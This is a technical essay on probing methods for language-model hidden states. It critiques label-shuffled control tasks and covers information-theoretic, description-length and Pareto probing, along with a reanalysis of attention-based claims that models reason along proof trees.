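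With shuffled labels, the test set still has two As and two Bs, but any number can get either. Suppose that the shuffled training labels have led the memorising probe to answer A, B, A and B. The shuffle can produce six different sets of test labels, all equally likely:

| Test labels for 1, 3, 7, 9 | Memorising probe, number right | Constant probe, number right |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 2 | 2 |
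| A, B, A, B | 4 | 2 |
| A, B, B, A | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, A, B | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, B, A | 0 | 2 |
| B, B, A, A | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Both probes average 50 per cent, and the same would happen with any other set of answers. In general, if there are $K$ equally common labels and the test label $y$ is independent of the test state $h$ and of the data that trained the probe $f$, then

$$P(f(h) = y) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} P(f(h)=c)\cdot\frac{1}{K} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

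This calculation doesn't depend on the size or form of $f$. If some labels are more common than others, a probe does best on average by guessing the most common one. A label-shuffled control on held-out data therefore can't detect a probe's capacity, because probes score the same regardless of how much they can memorise.

Accuracy on the training data would show the difference, because a probe with enough capacity can fit shuffled labels perfectly there. Hewitt and Liang mention earlier work that used completely random labels in this way to study how much neural networks can memorise. But papers with a label-shuffled control usually report only the held-out score.

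Shuffling labels is still useful for detecting errors in the scoring or the data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels but not the test labels, and describes the result as a check on whether performance depends on the match between labels and hidden states. With a sound procedure, any probe should then score at chance, so a score well above chance would indicate an error.

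### What recent papers call a control task

Some recent papers build the control as Hewitt and Liang did. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word in its tagging dataset one random tag and keeps that tag across the training, validation and test data. A probe that memorizes the tags in training can therefore do well on the test data, so a low score suggests that the probe has limited ability to memorize them.

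Other papers cite Hewitt and Liang but shuffle the labels. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), which probes models that combine images and text, shuffles the correct labels, calls this a control task and presents the poor scores as support for its probes. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), on models that generate images, shuffles the labels within each part of the data. Held-out performance should then stay at chance, as the paper says, but this means the control doesn't test how much the probe can memorise.

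The clearest case is by Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*. They trained linear probes on a model's hidden states to predict the answer letters of 191 multiple-choice questions about images. For the control, they gave each question a random letter from A to D. Five-fold cross-validation kept training and test questions apart, so the expected control accuracy is 25 per cent for any probe, whatever its capacity. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that their selectivity of over 25 points rules out probe capacity alone as an explanation.

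The probes may have had enough capacity to learn the task themselves. Each hidden state has 2,048 values, and each probe trained on about 153 questions. With more values than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly unless a strong penalty prevents it. The control would still have come out at chance. Zhang and colleagues may be right about their probe, since 153 questions are few for learning anything elaborate that carries over to new questions, but the random-letter control only subtracts about 25 points from the real accuracy.

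*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes to sort the evidence available to a model into one of three classes. With the real labels, accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. With shuffled labels, it stays between 0.326 and 0.341 for every model. The paper concludes only that the probe's performance depends on meaningful labels, which the control supports.

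A shuffle can also preserve part of the structure in the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must update its answer after every symbol, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. The paper swaps whole sequences of labels between examples, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. A control probe can then learn which label is most common at each position, but nothing about the particular sequence. On the odd-or-even task, its mean accuracy stays between 0.4980 and 0.5020, compared with 0.5000 from knowing only the position. The paper reports this as selectivity "following Hewitt and Liang", although a larger probe would have scored about the same.

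The confusion may come partly from summaries of the method. Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report a control task, but they define one as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that the same inputs reappear with the same labels in the test data. A reader who follows that definition could build a label-shuffled control in good faith.

Another solution is to prevent the probe from relying on memorised answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains linear probes to count how often a given letter occurs in a word. Every word has a fixed count for a given letter, so the real task resembles a control task. The paper therefore tests its probes only on words absent from the training data. This rules out a lookup table, but not a probe that has learned a general rule for counting letters from a stored spelling.

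### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task has no learned parameters. It is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. Its accuracy is

$$1 - u \cdot e,$$

where $u$ is the share of test words that are new and $e$ is the error rate of always guessing the most common label. If 5 per cent of the words are new and that guess is wrong 80 per cent of the time, the lookup table scores 96 per cent.

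So a probe without adjustable parameters can still memorise a lot. Hou and colleagues' nearest-neighbours classifier, which votes among stored examples, is much like the lookup table. How much it can memorise depends on whether each number or sentence can be identified from its attention weights, and their test on a random network doesn't measure that for the trained model.

The 2020 paper also questions penalising a probe for memorising, since people memorise words when they learn a language. It favours using the most accurate probe available and treats ease of extraction as a separate matter that still needs a proper definition. Description-length probing tries to provide one. The paper's position makes sense for measuring how much information a hidden state contains. But to claim that the model has carried out a reasoning step, a researcher has to rule out memorisation by the probe.

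Hewitt and Liang's probe with one hidden layer often mistook singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plural ones. Their linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the hidden-layer probe combined two cues, a proper name and a plural ending, into a distinction that ELMo may not make. The 2020 paper replies that such errors call for a better probe, because more complex probes are more accurate overall. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is only a hypothesis about a handful of errors they inspected, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

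Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a more damaging problem. They let GPT-2 act as its own probe. The input contains the sentence and the word in question, preceded by 200 trained vectors that steer GPT-2 towards the task, and the model's next token is the predicted tag. GPT-2's own parameters don't change. They compared this with a linear probe and a network of two layers, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters:

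| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

Selectivity and results on a random model point to different conclusions about prompting. On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, 19.80, against 24.43 for the network and 40.81 for the linear probe. By that measure, it is the most likely to have learned the task itself. On the random model, however, it hardly beats always guessing the most common tag, while the other two do far better, which suggests that prompting learns the least by itself.

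Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that learning the random tags depends only on the probe. If that were true, a probe should learn them about equally well from any hidden states. But control accuracy was lower for all three probes with an untrained GPT-2 than with the trained one, and for prompting it fell from 74.48 to 7.66. Control accuracy therefore depends both on the probe and on how easily it can tell words apart in the representation.

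Hewitt and Liang had relied on the same dependence when they compared ELMo's layers, but in their experiment the untrained network made memorising easier. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters.

Selectivity can still compare two probes on the same hidden states. The 21.6-point gap in selectivity between the linear probe and the one-layer network on ELMo is a difference between probes, because both read the same layer. Li and colleagues compare probes that read different representations. Their linear probe reads only the last layer, their two-layer network reads a learned mixture of all layers, and the trained vectors in prompting change the computation inside GPT-2. A difference in selectivity between these methods may therefore not come from the probes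 alone.

### A control task for reasoning steps

A control task for reasoning trees needs labels with the same form and frequency as the real ones, assigned to something that recurs in new problems. The probe's input must also contain some information about the recurring element, or the probe will perform at chance on the control task for that reason alone.

The number task suits a control task well because Hou and colleagues' lists draw on a limited stock of numbers, so the same number appears in many lists. Very small numbers are nearly always among the two smallest in a list of 16. A probe that can recognise a number from its row of attention weights could therefore take a shortcut by memorising how often that number belongs to the tree.

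For a control task, a researcher could randomly label one number in eight as "in the tree", the real frequency for k = 2, and keep those labels fixed across all lists. The researcher would then train the same nearest-neighbours classifier on the same rows. A good score on new lists would show that the rows identify the numbers and that the classifier can use this to predict the labels. A score no better than chance would make this shortcut unlikely.

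In logic puzzles, the recurring unit could be a whole statement, such as "Erin is cold", if enough statements occur in more than one puzzle. Science questions are harder because a fact about magnets or rainfall may be needed only once in the dataset, so the researcher would have to attach the labels to something coarser, such as a statement's position in the text.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) do this for written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probably the closest published example. They take hidden states from a model's chain of thought and insert them, one at a time, into a run where the model must answer immediately. A linear probe then predicts from each hidden state whether inserting it leads to the right answer. Inserting early states leads to the right answer more often than inserting late ones, so a probe could do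 fairly well by detecting only a state's position in the chain.

Their control task gives all states at the same position in the chain one fixed random label. They measure the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen successful state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over 25 tasks, the results are:

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
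|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probe can partly learn the random labels assigned to positions, so it can read something about position from the hidden state. The real labels are much easier to learn, so position doesn't explain most of the result. The probe scores slightly above 0.5 on the shuffled labels because each position keeps its success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas use the shuffled labels to check whether the probe separates good from bad states at the same position. It does, except on Qwen's causal judgement task, where the margin is very small. On that task, the probe also did slightly worse on the real labels than on the random ones.

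All these controls measure the probe's memory for a number, a statement or a position. A probe that works out the second smallest number from a stored list has instead learned a rule. Random labels for single numbers would not reveal this, because comparing numbers would not help the probe predict them.

A control for that possibility could keep the rule but rank the numbers in a random order, fixed across all lists, instead of by size. Suppose this ranking puts 9 first, then 1, 7 and 3. For the list 7, 3, 9, 1, the second number in the ranking is 1, so the tree contains 9 and 1, with 1 at the root. The labels have the same structure as before, but a model trained to sort by size would not need to compute them. If a probe on the model's hidden states recovered this tree in new lists, the probe itself would almost certainly have compared the numbers.

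A failure would be harder to interpret. The probe would have to memorise the arbitrary ranking as well as compare the numbers, so it could fail this control and still be able to find the second smallest number by itself. Real size may also be easy to read from the hidden states, which would help a probe compare numbers by size but not by the arbitrary ranking.

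## Should a probe be kept simple?

Many researchers keep a probe simple, usually linear, to try to stop it from learning the rule of a task. A linear probe can't find the second smallest number in a stored list, so if it can read that number from a hidden state, the network must have done the hard part. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), which probes models for directions and angles, gives this reason for using linear probes. In its preliminary tests, nonlinear probes scored higher but led to the same conclusions about which model did better and in which layers.

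Simple probes also resemble the parts of a model that read its hidden states. A transformer layer computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying the rescaled hidden state by matrices, so the next layer could directly use a property that a linear probe can read. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear probes to architectural constraints.

Models are rarely trained to make properties readable by a linear probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, repeat an earlier objection that it is therefore foolish to expect models to store them that way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A low score from a linear probe may therefore mean only that the model stores the information in another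 form.

### The argument for the most accurate probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which objected to control tasks, rejects the preference for simple probes altogether. It treats probing as an attempt to estimate how much information a hidden state $R$ contains about a label $Y$. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $R$ and makes the best possible use of it.

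Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(Y \mid R)$, but a probe supplies estimates $q(Y \mid R)$. Its average loss in bits is

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\log_2 q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy $H(Y)$ is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT has a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's hidden states therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A probe with a loss of 0.50 would show only that they contain at least 3.11 bits. Since every probe gives a lower bound, the one with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is.

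A probe can learn to predict the label from the hidden state only if the state contains information about the label. On this view, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the state encodes the label or the probe has learned the task. But the same argument applies to a state that merely stores the list 7, 3, 9, 1, because the list contains all the information needed to find its second smallest number.

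### Why a hidden state cannot add information

The paper then derives an uncomfortable consequence for its own approach. The data-processing inequality states that a computation on some data can't increase the data's information about anything else. A hidden state is the result of a computation on the input text $X$, so

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;R).$$

If every input has its own hidden state, some function $g$ recovers the input from the state, $g(R) = X$. Applying the inequality again gives

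$$I(Y;R) \ge I(Y;g(R)) = I(Y;X).$$

A hidden state must contain exactly as much information about grammar, or about the answer to a puzzle, as the text itself. The paper therefore calls the search for syntax in such states "nonsensical" under its own definition.

The paper only assumed that BERT's states are unique, because two of countably many sentences are extremely unlikely to share a state. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved uniqueness for the last token's state in GPT-type models. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not invertible in the stricter mathematical sense, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the function $g$ only has to work on states that real inputs produce.

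The equality doesn't necessarily hold for attention-based probes. MechanisticProbe's input can't contain more information than the list, and it may well contain less, because MechanisticProbe discards most of the attention weights.

### Control functions

As an alternative to control tasks, the paper introduces control functions, which leave the labels alone and remove information from the hidden state. The examples in the paper remove the context. They map a word's hidden state back to the word and then to a vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in this way:

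$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R).$$

In practice, a researcher trains one probe on BERT's hidden states and another on the context-free vectors, then subtracts the first probe's loss from the second's. For English tags, the loss is 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, an older method that gives each word one trained vector. The estimated gain is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the uncertainty about the tag. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For labels that describe the grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all eleven, but at most 12.2 per cent.

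In Basque, the estimated gain for tags was −0.06 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$. The BERT probe was the best of 50 that the researchers trained, but it must still have been further from its optimum than the fastText probe. So even the best probe found in a search can fall far enough short of the optimum to reverse a comparison.

With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much information the rest of the sentence adds to the word alone. The paper acknowledges that this is a property of language and would be the same for any model with unique hidden states. In the number task, the corresponding gain would measure how much information the rest of the list adds to one number, which is a property of sorting, not of GPT-2.

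Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between an informative hidden state and a probe that has learned the task. They rewrite the loss as

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

so that a low loss can come from high information or from a low divergence, which they equate with a probe that has learned the task. But the formula doesn't separate the cases that matter for reasoning. A neural probe that finds the answer in a stored list and a linear probe that reads an answer the model has already marked both have full information and a divergence near zero.

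Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that choosing probes by selectivity or by gain leads to nearly the same choices. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call this high because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion. But those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18, so the experiment gives their claim little support.

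### Information that a limited probe can use

The solution is to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, which the 2020 critique recommends but does not attempt. Pimentel and Cotterell, who both co-wrote that critique, took this up in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They replace mutual information with a version for an observer with limited background knowledge and finite data, for whom processing can add information.

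Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the predictor. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big].$$

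Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss that the family can reach without seeing $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text, though an ordinary reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it.

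Suppose a probe's label is the position of the second smallest number in a list of four, which is position 2 in the list 7, 3, 9, 1. If all four positions are equally likely, the label has an entropy of 2 bits. The list determines the label, so their mutual information is also 2 bits. A linear probe can do little more than favour positions with lower numbers, and the lowest number is never the answer. If the numbers are spread evenly over a range, the probe can use only about 0.1 of the 2 bits. If the model adds a mark at the answer's position, the probe can use all 2 bits, even though the mutual information is unchanged.

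Usable information depends on the chosen family, so two researchers can get different values from the same hidden state without either making a mistake. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated reliably from samples if the family isn't too complex. A rich family may overfit when data is limited.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, penalize a probe for the effort it needs instead of setting a limit on that effort. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label to which a shared probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

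In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on an untrained probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

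where $B_s$ is block number $s$, $h_j$ is the hidden state that belongs to the label $y_j$, and $q_{s-1}$ is the probe after training on all the earlier blocks.

Suppose that Alice sends the position of the second smallest number for eight lists, in blocks of two, two and four. One model marks the answer's position in its hidden state, and another only stores the list. The probe is a small neural network that could eventually learn the task from either state. The probabilities it gives to the right labels are invented:

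| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Answer marked: probability, total bits | Bare list: probability, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 1/4 each, 4 bits | 1/4 each, 4 bits |
| 3–4 | 2 lists | 1/2 each, 2 bits | 1/4 each, 4 bits |
| 5–8 | 4 lists | 0.9 each, 0.6 bits | 1/2 each, 4 bits |
| All | | 6.6 bits | 12 bits |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits to encode. After thousands of lists, the probe might reach the same accuracy on both states, but the code for the bare list would still be longer because the probe needed more examples. The answer follows from the list with certainty, so a perfect probe would need no bits, and the whole code length in this task reflects how hard the answer is to learn.

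Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which counts the cost of the probe's parameters directly and removes units that the probe doesn't need. They tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random tags. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers, with lengths from the online code in thousands of bits:

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
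|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but it needs a much longer code. ELMo's two layers have such similar accuracies that their ranking changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length stayed the same. The probe on ELMo's first layer began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The variational code reduced these to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

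Code length also distinguished the trained ELMo from a version with random weights above the word vectors. For grammatical relations, a probe on the first layer was 94.0 per cent accurate with the trained network and 90.3 per cent with the random one, but the online code for the random one was 43 per cent longer. Voita and Titov write that the trained network always has the shorter code, but in their own results for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained network's variational code for the second layer was slightly longer.

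A short code doesn't prove that the model did the computation. The variational code depends on which parameter values the researcher treats as likely in advance, and Pimentel and colleagues warn that a suitable choice can favour almost any probe. The online code also depends on the probe's form and training. For example, a probe with built-in minimum and maximum operations may learn to find the second smallest number from very few lists, even without the model's hidden states. Code lengths are therefore most informative for comparing different hidden states with the same probe.

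### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should weigh both accuracy and simplicity. If only accuracy counts, we end up measuring the information in the sentence. Relying on simplicity alone favours trivial representations, such as a vector with a separate slot for each word, because a very simple probe can do little more than look up the word. In English, a lookup table gets 86 per cent of part-of-speech tags right.

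"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" (Pimentel et al., 2020) trains many probes on each representation and plots their accuracy against their complexity. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe matches or beats on both measures. A representation is better if its frontier is higher, and the area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes this in one number.

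One measure of a probe's complexity is how well it memorises shuffled labels, judged by its accuracy on the shuffled data it was trained on. Another measure, for linear probes, is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the probe's matrix. It is low when the matrix has small entries and uses few independent directions.

On part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, context-free vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy and turn to full parse trees. On parsing, BERT has a hypervolume of 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. It also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but is slightly behind fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27).

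A single easy label may not distinguish a model that reasons from one that only stores its input, which is a reason to probe for complete reasoning trees. Hou and colleagues instead split the tree into two questions to keep the probe simple. Plotting results for probes of different capacity would avoid having to choose between a hard label and a simple probe.

### Which probes count as simple?

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) agree that probes should have limited capacity but argue that they need not be linear. They prove that if two models with a standard output layer always give the same outputs, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift), under mild conditions such as hidden states that use all available dimensions. A family of probes should therefore be able to read the same property before and after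 any such map. Any finite-dimensional family that can do this must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree-1 case.

In a task about agreement between tokens, a restricted kind of degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) across several sizes of the Pythia language model. But a degree-2 probe can multiply two stored values, and if each value is 1 or −1, their product is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. The higher score may therefore come from the probe comparing the values itself. The theorem also covers only the final hidden states, while claims about reasoning steps usually concern earlier layers.

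### How much of the computation is left?

In the number task, the input determines both the answer and the whole reasoning tree. Mutual information is therefore at its maximum from the start and can't grow as the model reasons. A claim about a reasoning step has to be about how much of the computation the model has already done and how much is left for the probe to do.

Even a linear probe can do part of the reasoning. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the hidden state contains the list 7, 3, 9, 1 and the marks 0, 1, 0, 1, where a 1 marks each of the two smallest numbers. A linear probe can score each position by adding 100 times the mark to the number, which gives 7, 103, 9 and 101. The highest score is at the 3, which is the right answer. The model has selected the pair, but the probe has made the final comparison, and its accuracy is as high as if the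 model had made it. So perfect accuracy from a linear probe can't show that the model has completed both steps. A researcher would also have to probe for the pair, and test whether an even weaker probe or a shorter code separates the finished answer from the half-finished one.

The input is a natural baseline for such comparisons. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information, which measures what a predictor can use in one variable beyond what it can already get from another. Applied to probing, this would measure what a probe can use in the hidden state beyond what it can already get from the input, which is close to what we need to measure to support a claim about reasoning.

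Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) make a simpler comparison of this kind in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B while the models played games with hidden information, and trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. The prompt-based predictor did almost as well as the probes at predicting how often the opponent chose each action, which is nearly a simple average. But it stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

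Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transformed estimate, not just the raw observations. The comparison supports this conclusion, but it lacks a random-model baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from training.

Sobotka and colleagues also varied the number of inferences needed to identify the opponent's type. The probes on the larger models were more than 75 per cent accurate with one inference, but less than 65 per cent accurate with two and sometimes close to chance with three. Yet the larger models chose the best action more often with three inferences than with one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models chose their actions directly from the history and the payoffs, without working out the type. The models may instead have represented the type in a form that a linear probe can't read.

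## Do the attention results show that the model reasons along the tree?

Hou and colleagues take high MechanisticProbe scores to mean that a model's attention contains the reasoning tree, and they conclude that the model reasons along it. GPT-2's attention weights do contain much of the tree at small values of k. The evidence that the model reasons along the tree is weaker, and the LLaMA scores have simpler explanations. The objections to the scores and tests come from a new analysis of the published figures and code. The general doubts about attention weights come from a debate that other researchers began in 2019.

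### What the probe can learn from twelve values

The nearest-neighbours classifier can memorise examples and, with enough of them, approximate almost any rule, so its capacity is not inherently low. MechanisticProbe is limited by its small input, which in the number task is a row of twelve averaged weights for one number at a time. It therefore can't find the second smallest number by comparing numbers, as a probe with access to a stored list could.

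That mostly answers the worry that the probe has learned to sort. But a row of attention weights may still reveal roughly how large its number is, and size alone goes a long way. Suppose that the numbers are spread evenly over a range and that one of them lies a fraction $u$ of the way up. The chance that it is among the two smallest of 16 is

$$(1-u)^{15} + 15u(1-u)^{14},$$

where the first term covers the case in which none of the other 15 numbers is smaller, and the second the case in which exactly one is. A probe that knows only $u$ does best if it puts every number from the lowest 13 or 14 per cent of the range in the tree. Its F1 is then about 75 for "in the tree" and 96 for "outside", an average of 86. Rescaled against the random network, that is a usefulness score of 72. The same calculation for every k gives:

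| k | Usefulness from size alone, at best (approximate) | Usefulness, fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 92.94 |
| 2 | 72 | 93.71 |
| 3 | 76 | 91.62 |
| 4 | 79 | 88.34 |
| 5 | 80 | 87.54 |
| 6 | 80 | 86.89 |
| 7 | 80 | 76.61 |
| 8 | 80 | 78.73 |

At k = 7 and k = 8, GPT-2's scores are no higher than the size of each number alone could produce, so they aren't evidence that the model compared any numbers. Up to k = 6, the scores are higher than that. The clearest case is the height score at k = 2, where size alone could produce only about 49 and GPT-2 gets 98.05, so the attention to a number must depend on the rest of the list.

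Some of this dependence follows from how attention is normalized. The weights sum to one, so a head that always scores smaller numbers higher will give 3 a large weight in a list of large numbers and a smaller weight next to 1 and 2. The model does compare the numbers this way, but in one step rather than two.

### What the random network leaves open

The random-model baseline can't show how much the probe could memorise from the trained model, because the attention in a random GPT-2 contains little for a probe to memorise. With the usual starting parameters, the attention weights in a first-layer head differ from uniform by roughly 30 per cent, and averaging over twelve heads reduces this to about 9 per cent. A fine-tuned model's attention rows could be far more distinctive.

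On ProofWriter puzzles with only two statements, the probe gets a perfect height F1 from both LLaMA and the random network. The formula for the height score then gives 0/0, although Hou and colleagues report 100. With four or more statements, the random network's height F1 drops to between 44 and 55, about what guessing would give. But its usefulness F1 is 63.31 with eight statements, when guessing would give at most about 50. So something in the layout, wording or repetition of the puzzles gives away part of the label even to an untrained network. A trained network may pick up more of the same cues, and the rescaling would count that as evidence of the tree. The random LLaMA's different prompt, pooling and number of layers could also explain some of the small gap in usefulness F1 at 24 statements.

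Researchers have reason to take random networks seriously. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that some early probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) examined what a random transformer can already compute. They froze the randomly initialized layers of two-layer transformers and trained only the input embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into a prediction.

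With hidden states of 1,024 values, these models reached 100 per cent accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and looking up a value stored earlier in the input. With hidden states of 16 values, they reached only 1.3 per cent on modular addition and 7.5 per cent on the lookup task.

On the lookup task, the model's attention pattern resembles step-by-step reasoning. Given "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the model must answer 2. A head in the untrained first layer linked each value to the letter before it, and a head in the untrained second layer linked the final b to the 2. Fully trained models often develop the same arrangement. A two-step attention pattern can therefore appear in untrained layers when the inputs have the right form.

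But a probe on an ordinary random network might still do poorly. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, which is closer to probing a frozen random network, accuracy was 17.7 per cent on the lookup task and 0.4 per cent on new modular sums. It stayed high only on balanced parentheses, at 92.3 per cent. So the baseline that Hou and colleagues used is probably a fair test of training as a whole, but it can't show whether the attention layers themselves had to learn the pattern.

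A stricter baseline would be a GPT-2 whose layers are random and frozen, with only the embeddings trained on the number task. The fine-tuning tests already give a reason to try this, since training only the MLP parameters produced nearly the same attention pattern as training all the parameters.

### Other ways to get the same curves

At k = 2, the height label only marks which of the two smallest numbers is the answer. A high height score therefore means that the last token's attention singles out the answer, as it does in GPT-2 from about layer 10. The model could be choosing between the two numbers at that point. It could also have computed the answer by layer 9, by any method, and then attended to the matching number in the list to copy it, in which case the late attention would be a result of the choice.

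Only the last token can attend to the whole list, so no earlier token could have determined the answer alone. But the last token's hidden state has already passed through nine layers by then, and MechanisticProbe doesn't use it as input. A model that ranks the numbers by counting could also end by attending to the answer. The early attention to the k smallest numbers fits the tree better than it fits counting, which must also take the larger numbers into account. But it also fits a model that deletes the minimum first.

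The height scores on ProofWriter have a simpler explanation. If the labels always put facts at height 0 and rules at height 1, as in the example about Erin, a classifier given only whether each sentence is a fact or a rule would score 100, higher than LLaMA's scores with four or more statements. LLaMA can surely distinguish "Erin is cold" from "If someone is cold then they are rough" without constructing a proof. Position gives the same information, because the code in *MechanisticProbe* puts all the facts before all the rules when it records attention.

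Shared words could also explain some of the usefulness scores. A question about whether Erin is rough shares a name with the fact and an adjective with the rule. In ARC, a useful statement about magnets probably resembles a question about magnets. Such overlap would be consistent with near-perfect usefulness scores on questions that LLaMA answers correctly only 56 per cent of the time. A researcher could test both explanations by training the same classifier on sentence type, position and word overlap, without any attention weights.

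The curves across layers are also hard to read, because each added layer gives the classifier another input. Suppose that every layer contains the same weak signal, one standard deviation in size, with independent noise, and that the two labels are equally common. An ideal classifier that reads $\ell$ layers is then right with probability

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{\ell}/2\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 69 per cent with one layer, 84 per cent with four and 96 per cent with twelve, though no layer does anything that the first one didn't.

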